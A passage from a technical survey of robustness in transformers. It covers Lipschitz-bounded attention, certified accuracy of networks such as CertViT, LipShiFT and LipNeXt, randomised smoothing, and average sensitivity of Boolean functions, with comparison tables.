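In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) use a different penalty. They bound how strongly each number in an attention layer's output can depend on each number in its input, then penalise the sum of these bounds. In one layer of a vision transformer, the sum fell from 833 to 0.04.

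They also compared several designs on CIFAR-10, using a small vision transformer and L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. Training times are relative to the ordinary transformer's.

| Design | Change | No attack | Two-step attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 87.1% | 22.4% | 1.0 |
| Squared-distance attention | New scores | 79.7% | 13.4% | 2.5 |
| LipsFormer | New scores and normalisation | 71.1% | 4.2% | 5.5 |
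| SpecFormer | Penalty | 88.5% | 29.5% | 1.5 |
| ART | Penalty | 85.1% | 48.3% | 1.25 |

The two redesigned networks were less accurate than the ordinary transformer and easier to fool. A finite Lipschitz constant evidently wasn't enough to make them robust, though the test was severe for Lipschitz networks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.74, about 12 times the size at which researchers usually certify such networks.

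Two attack steps are too few to show that the penalised networks are robust. On CIFAR-100, ART was 25.5% accurate against a single-step attack and 26.3% accurate against the two-step attack, whereas the other designs built on the same transformer did much worse against two steps than against one. ART's result could be a sign of gradient masking, which a stronger attack would help to confirm or rule out.

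### Capping the weights throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues set a maximum spectral norm for each weight matrix before training and enforced it after every step. They used the Muon optimiser, whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so they could calculate how much to shrink each matrix to keep it under the limit. One of their methods scales down the whole matrix, and another mainly reduces its largest singular values.

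They also removed the transformer's normalisation layers, limited the size of the vectors that represent the input tokens, and divided the inner products of queries and keys by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. If the numbers in a query and a key each have a root mean square of at most 1, their inner product lies between $-d$ and $d$, so dividing by $d$ gives a score between −1 and 1. The attention function then has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when changes to its input and output are measured by the largest root-mean-square change to any token.

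The usual residual connection, $x + g(x)$, is a further problem. Even if the block $g$ has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such steps can reach 4,096. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average over $N$ layers instead:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,g(x).$$

If every block has a constant of 1, so does the whole network. If every block has a constant of 2, the bound for 12 layers is $(13/12)^{12} \approx 2.6$, compared with $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ for the usual connection.

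This keeps the bound small only when the blocks have small constants, and accurate language models needed larger constants. The largest models had 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token of internet text. A model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Raising the cap on each matrix from 1 to 8 gave 36.5% accuracy with a bound of $10^{110}$. With a cap of 16 and four times as much training text as the baseline, accuracy reached 39.5%, but the bound rose to $10^{264}$. Using LipsFormer's components in the same setting gave 30.1% accuracy and a bound of $10^{130}$.

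These bounds cover every input the model can receive, since the input vectors have a limited size, but they may be far too high. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside the model with the $10^{264}$ bound was 160, so the model was operating far from the worst case the bound allows for. Even so, a certificate based on the proved bound would have a radius of practically zero.

A much smaller model, with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, did better. It predicted 60% of characters in Shakespeare's text correctly and had a lower loss than a published baseline, which may have been poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial robustness on a fully connected image classifier, which has no attention layers. Their transformer results show how accuracy trades off against the bound but include no certified accuracy.

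### Certified accuracy with attention

CertViT, which Gupta and Verma introduced in 2023, starts from a vision transformer that uses squared-distance attention and was pretrained on ImageNet. It then alternates between shrinking the weights, which lowers each layer's Lipschitz constant, and adjusting them to recover accuracy. Menon and colleagues list its certified accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 36/255 (about 0.14) as 33.1% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

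Its accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images was 75.1%, close to that of several certified convolutional networks, so the weakness was mainly in its margins or its Lipschitz bound.

LipShiFT, the network of Menon and colleagues, certifies far more images, 63.2% on CIFAR-10. It contains no attention, although they describe it as a vision transformer. Instead, it shifts some channels of the image sideways or up and down, so that each position receives information from its neighbours. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

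LipShiFT's certificates also have a gap in their proof. During training, the network uses dropout, which randomly sets some internal values to zero. When computing certificates, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. They justify this as an empirical correction, but dropout is normally off when a network classifies an image, so the reduced number may not be a valid upper bound. In their tests, the highest dropout rate gave the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling. AutoAttack left 65.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, slightly more than the 63.2% that LipShiFT certified. This result doesn't contradict the certified figure, but it doesn't prove that the bound is valid either.

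### Replacing attention with shifts

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, wanted a certified classifier that would keep improving with size, as transformers do. They rejected attention because it offers no easy way to control the Lipschitz constant, and used shifts instead. One LipNeXt block computes

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big).$$

Here $X$ is the network's intermediate image and $p$ adds information about position. The matrices $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of vectors. The operation $S$ shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, wrapping values around at the edges. The function $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so a stack of blocks of any depth has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

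Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately, wraps around at the edges and preserves all L2 distances, it must have exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without the shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network loses track of absolute position if every channel is shifted.

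LipNeXt thus gives up the input-dependent weights and immediate long-range connections of attention in exchange for a constant that doesn't grow with depth.

The table compares certified accuracy at 36/255 in L2 for networks trained without computer-generated images. BRONet is a convolutional network from 2025.

| Network | How positions interact | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
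| CertViT | Squared-distance attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% |
| BRONet | Convolution | 70.6% | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Shifts | 73.2% | 44.1% | 35.0% |

With generated images and 512 million parameters, LipNeXt reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. On the full ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters had an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. A second version, trained for a perturbation size of 1, had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that size. The previous best Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

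Larger networks had higher certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy for perturbations of size 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling its depth from 32 to 64 blocks added less than a percentage point.

LipNeXt's certificates depend on its matrices staying orthogonal. Training updates these matrices with an approximate formula, and small errors accumulate until the program restores exact orthogonality at the end of each pass through the data. Training also uses 16-bit arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant's validity therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training, as well as on the program that computes the certificates.

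In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. The available figures are consistent with this view. CertViT certifies less than half as many CIFAR-10 images as BRONet at the same radius, and LipShiFT and LipNeXt don't use attention. But CertViT dates from 2023, and its low scores don't prove that attention itself prevents good certificates. Training a squared-distance transformer with LipNeXt's losses and data would be a fairer test.

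### Smoothing any classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the network's design unchanged. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \; p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

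Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its inverse turns a vote share into a score. For example, it maps 0.5 to 0 and 0.84 to about 1. Brau and colleagues explain that the score $\Phi^{-1}(p_c(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ in L2 distance for any original classifier.

A classifier with one input $x$ shows why the original slope doesn't matter. Suppose it answers A when $x$ is positive and B otherwise, so its label jumps at zero. After smoothing with noise, the share of votes for A changes gradually with $x$. This share is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, and the corresponding score is $x/\sigma$, whose slope is exactly $1/\sigma$.

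A perturbation of size $r$ can lower the leading class's score by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise a rival's by the same amount. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two largest vote shares, the safe radius of the smoothed classifier is therefore at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. More noise increases the radius for the same vote shares, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy and brings the shares closer together.

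Smoothing also gives a transformer a form of confidence-based global robustness, with the vote share as the confidence. If the leading share exceeds $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$, which is 84% for $\varepsilon = \sigma = 0.5$, the label is robust at $\varepsilon$. Every input above this threshold therefore satisfies the asymmetric condition, and two such inputs with different labels must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

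This guarantee applies to the exact vote shares, which nobody can compute for a large network. Practitioners estimate them from a finite number of runs, and the estimate can be wrong. Hu and colleagues say that false certificates usually occur less than 0.1% of the time, but they consider even this too often for security-critical uses. They also say that the estimate usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. This much computation has limited most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer.

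Extra runs increase the certified radius slowly. If all $n$ votes agree and the certificate may be wrong with probability 0.001, the true vote share is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.2 with 1,000 runs, 1.6 with 10,000 and 1.9 with 100,000. A Lipschitz network such as LipNeXt needs only one run.

### Smoothed transformers

A transformer trained on clean photographs usually classifies noisy ones poorly. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed most of the noise from each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images, before passing it to a pretrained vision transformer. They certified an accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an L2 perturbation size of 0.5. Neither of LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter networks could match this, since the first certifies only 41.2% at the much smaller size of 0.14 and the second classifies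 only 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly. Smoothing can thus certify large transformers at much higher accuracy than Lipschitz attention has achieved, but it requires many more runs and carries a small risk of error.

More recent smoothing results don't give a reliable update for transformers. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds noise both to the input and inside a convolutional network, partly through randomised attention, and reports 55.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet at size 0.5. It argues in part that stacking blocks with a constant of 2 gives a network with a constant of 2. In general the constants multiply, so ten such blocks could have a constant of 1,024. The vote formula also doesn't explain the paper's largest radii. At $\sigma = 0.25$, certifying a radius of 1.5 with that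 formula would take about seven billion unanimous votes per image, yet the paper reports certifying 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius.

Text transformers need another kind of noise, because adding Gaussian noise to a word has no obvious meaning. Bouri and colleagues describe methods that randomly replace words with synonyms or add noise to the vectors that represent them. They compared several defences for BERT on film reviews against TextFooler, an attack that substitutes similar words. Ordinary BERT classified 10.3% of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 84.4% for a smoothed version called Text-CRS. These accuracies were measured under attack and are not certified. Certificates for text often assume the defender knows which synonyms an attacker will use, which Bouri and colleagues consider unrealistic.

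## Average sensitivity over all inputs

A worst-case guarantee for attention is hard to obtain because a few extreme inputs can determine it. Average sensitivity also covers the whole input space, but it averages over inputs instead of taking the worst one. Theorists developed it for functions that label strings of bits, and researchers now use it to study which functions transformers tend to learn.

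### Counting flips

Take a function $f$ that gives every string of $n$ bits one of two labels. Its sensitivity at a string $x$ is the number of single-bit flips that change the label. If $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, the average sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x \#\{i : f(x^{(i)}) \ne f(x)\}.$$

Dividing this by $n$ gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the label.

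Parity, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd, changes with every flip, so its average sensitivity on three bits is 3. Majority outputs the more common bit. No single flip changes its output at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips change it at each of the other six strings, so its average sensitivity is $12/8 = 1.5$. A function that copies the first bit has average sensitivity 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output.

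| Function | Average, 3 bits | Average, 101 bits | Highest, 101 bits | Strings with sensitivity 0, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | 101 | 0% |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 | 51 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A function is pointwise robust to one bit flip at a string exactly when its sensitivity there is 0. Average sensitivity can be a misleading measure of this robustness. On 101 bits, the function that copies the first bit has a much lower average sensitivity than majority, but it is not robust at any string, while majority is robust at 84% of them.

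Every non-constant function has at least one input string with sensitivity 1 or more. This is the discrete counterpart of the impossibility result for the naive global condition.

Average sensitivity limits the effect of random noise. If each bit of a random string flips independently with probability $p$, the label changes with probability at most $p \cdot \mathrm{as}(f)$ (Peters, Deng et al., 2026, *Trapped by simplicity*). For the 101-bit majority function and $p = 1\%$, this bound is about 8%.

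### One symbol in a long input

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that changing any one symbol except the last in an $n$-symbol input changes a transformer's final output by at most a constant divided by $n$. The last symbol is excluded because the network reads off its answer at that position. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and heads, parameters that don't grow with the input, and a finite Lipschitz constant for every component on the values it receives.

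If every inner product of a query and a key lies between $-A$ and $A$, no attention weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

The changed token's own vector may move a lot, but every other token gives it only a small weight, so the other tokens' vectors move by an amount proportional to $1/n$. In the next layer, the last token averages one large change with a small weight and many small changes, so the total is again proportional to $1/n$. The same argument applies to every further layer, with a larger constant each time.

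The constant can be very large. With $A = 1$ and 1,001 tokens, no token can receive more than 0.74% of the attention. With $A = 10$, under the formula, a single token could receive all the attention until the input has about 485 million tokens. Hahn notes that the results are asymptotic and may not limit practical systems.

The theorem also limits only how much the score can change, and a tiny change in score can still change the label if the margin is tiny too. For parity, every flip must change the label, so the margin has to shrink as the input grows. Hahn shows that the network's predictions end up no better than chance, as measured by the usual training loss.

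### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn's bound suggests that transformers should struggle even to copy the first bit of an input, but they learn to do this easily. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) points to normalisation as a way around the bound, because it can greatly amplify a small change. A transformer with normalisation can compute parity, but training rarely finds the necessary parameters for long inputs.

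Hahn and Rofin explain this by showing that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile in its parameters. They add a tiny random change to all the parameters and measure the average squared change in the output. For a transformer with outputs of 1 and −1 that is wide enough for its depth, this change is, on sufficiently long inputs, at least about

$$\frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n}.$$

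For parity the ratio is 1, an error as large as that of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between the two labels. For majority and the first bit, the ratio approaches zero as inputs grow, so the theorem predicts no such difficulty. A model that computes parity is fragile because it needs strong amplification from normalisation, which a slight change in the parameters usually destroys. Gradient descent therefore has to find a very narrow minimum.

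Their experiments fit this explanation. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The measured fragility grew steadily with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority and the first bit. When a transformer could write down the parity of each prefix, fragility stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step then depends on only a few symbols. The theory covers encoders and describes the minima rather than the path training takes towards them.

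*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. One layer therefore cannot compute parity. The bound is nearly tight, since the average sensitivity of majority grows at about this rate. It does not hold for deeper transformers, as two layers are enough to compute parity, and four are enough without normalisation. The four-layer construction is consistent with Hahn's theorem because it allows position information to grow with input length and requires only the correct label, however small the margin.

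In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) examine how sensitivity varies between strings, not just its average. They prove that a transformer with random parameters almost surely has strings of sensitivity 0 once inputs are long enough. Such a transformer therefore almost surely computes neither parity nor the first bit at those lengths, even though the first bit has an average sensitivity of only 1. At moderate lengths, the transformers they trained still learned to copy the first bit reliably.

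The theorem guarantees robustness for only a tiny fraction of strings. For a transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, it guarantees at least about $n^{27}$ robust strings of length $n$. If 1,000 bits were long enough for the theorem to apply, that would be $10^{81}$ strings out of $10^{301}$. In experiments, however, the sensitivities of random transformers were heavily concentrated near zero, a much stronger tendency than the theorem guarantees.

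### Experiments on bit strings

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, untrained transformers were far more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, but transformers had somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

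They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no training errors. Many functions fit such data equally well, so which one a network learns reflects its bias. Over 15 datasets, with 100 trained models for each, the transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs.

This bias helps on some tasks and hurts on others. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. When the label was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, transformers learned it even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. LSTMs memorised the training data and did little better than chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues say low sensitivity may be related to the transformers' success but doesn't directly explain it. They also found that transformers weren't consistently less sensitive than LSTMs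 on two sets of film reviews.

Peters and colleagues show how the bias can lead to wrong answers. They flipped some of the input bits during training but kept the labels correct, then tested on clean strings. Transformers could still learn parities and majorities of a few bits, but they usually failed on random functions of a few bits, even though they predicted the noisy data almost as well as possible.

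For example, suppose the label is A only for 111, and each bit flips with probability 25%. When the network sees 111, the original string was 111 only 42% of the time, so B is the best answer for every string. A constant function, with sensitivity 0, thus fits the noisy data better than the true one, whose average sensitivity is 0.75. A model that learns the constant is perfectly robust but misclassifies 111. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) likewise finds that the bias helps transformers learn from noisy data but can stop them learning complex features when shortcuts are available.

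### Experiments on images and text

Photographs have no bits to flip in this sense, so *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) instead adds Gaussian noise to one image patch, or to one token's vector, and checks whether the label changes. Averaging over patches or tokens and over training examples gives the share of these changes that alter the label. The amount of noise differs between datasets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

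| Task | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1% and 0.5% | ResNet-18 8.3%, ConvMixer 8.3%, DenseNet-121 36.7% |
| Clothing images | 1.0% | Convolutional 4.5%, fully connected 5.1% and 5.6% |
| ImageNet, pretrained networks | 1.9% | ConvNeXt 3.4% |
| Matching sentences (MRPC) | 0.2% | LSTM 15% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 3% | LSTM 9% |

The text transformer is RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trained here from scratch. ConvMixer divides an image into patches as a vision transformer does, but it mixes them with convolutions. Its high sensitivity suggests that patches alone don't explain the transformers' low scores. The comparison doesn't isolate attention, though, because the networks also differ in other ways. The gap was also smaller when Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to the whole image at once.

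In the text experiments, the noise had a variance of 15, compared with about 1 for the normalised token vectors, so it largely replaced the token. The low scores in these experiments mean that RoBERTa's label rarely depends on any one token, not that the label would stay the same if all the tokens changed slightly.

To look for a link to robustness, Vasudeva and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost every kind. Training one of the transformers to be less sensitive, either with noisy images or with a penalty on output changes, improved its accuracy further, especially on noise and blur.

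The penalty experiment is better evidence than the comparison between architectures because it changes sensitivity while keeping the design fixed. But both training methods expose the network to noise, so better accuracy on noisy images is unsurprising and may not depend on average sensitivity itself. These corruptions are also not attacks. In the earlier comparison by Bai and colleagues, an ordinarily trained vision transformer and ResNet-50 both fell to 0% accuracy under attack at 4/255.

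An average over tokens also hides which tokens matter. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) measured each token's influence in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on 256-token sequences. Only five to ten tokens had a large share of the influence, and the first and last had the most. Haris and colleagues propose measuring how similar a model's outputs remain when noise affects every input at once. This measure extends more naturally to real numbers and captures combined changes, but it is still an average.

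### Low on average, steep at worst

A function with low average sensitivity can still be extremely sensitive at rare inputs. Suppose a function on 100 bits outputs A for one password and B for every other string. Flipping any one of the password's 100 bits changes the label, and each of the 100 resulting strings has exactly one bit whose flip changes it back. The average sensitivity is therefore $200/2^{100}$, or about $10^{-28}$, although the maximum sensitivity is 100, the same as parity's.

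Averages can also miss how steep a function is, because they count how often the label changes, not how far the score moves. In the earlier attention example with tokens $t$, $s$ and $-s$, the first output has the same sign as $t$, so the label changes at $t = 0$. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and moved by 0.01 in a random direction, the label changes with probability 0.5% whatever the value of $s$, even though the slope at $t = 0$ grows without limit as $s$ increases.

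Hahn's theorem doesn't conflict with that unlimited slope either, because it assumes a fixed set of symbols and bounded parameters, which limit the size of the tokens.

### Random strings and real inputs

The uniform average gives every string equal weight, so it mostly describes strings that look random. Of all strings of 10,000 bits, about 95% have between 4,900 and 5,100 ones. Strings with an obvious pattern, such as long runs of the same bit, contribute almost nothing to the average.

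A deployed classifier may receive inputs that are very different from uniformly random ones. Suppose the 101-bit majority function counts votes. If every election is decided by one vote, every input has sensitivity 51, far above the uniform average of 8.0. If the winner always gets at least 60 votes, every input has sensitivity 0. Random text is even less representative, since randomly chosen words rarely form a sentence, and a classifier's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real reviews.

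Vasudeva and colleagues avoid meaningless inputs by starting from training images and sentences. Their measure is therefore an average over a data distribution, like robust accuracy, rather than over the whole input space.
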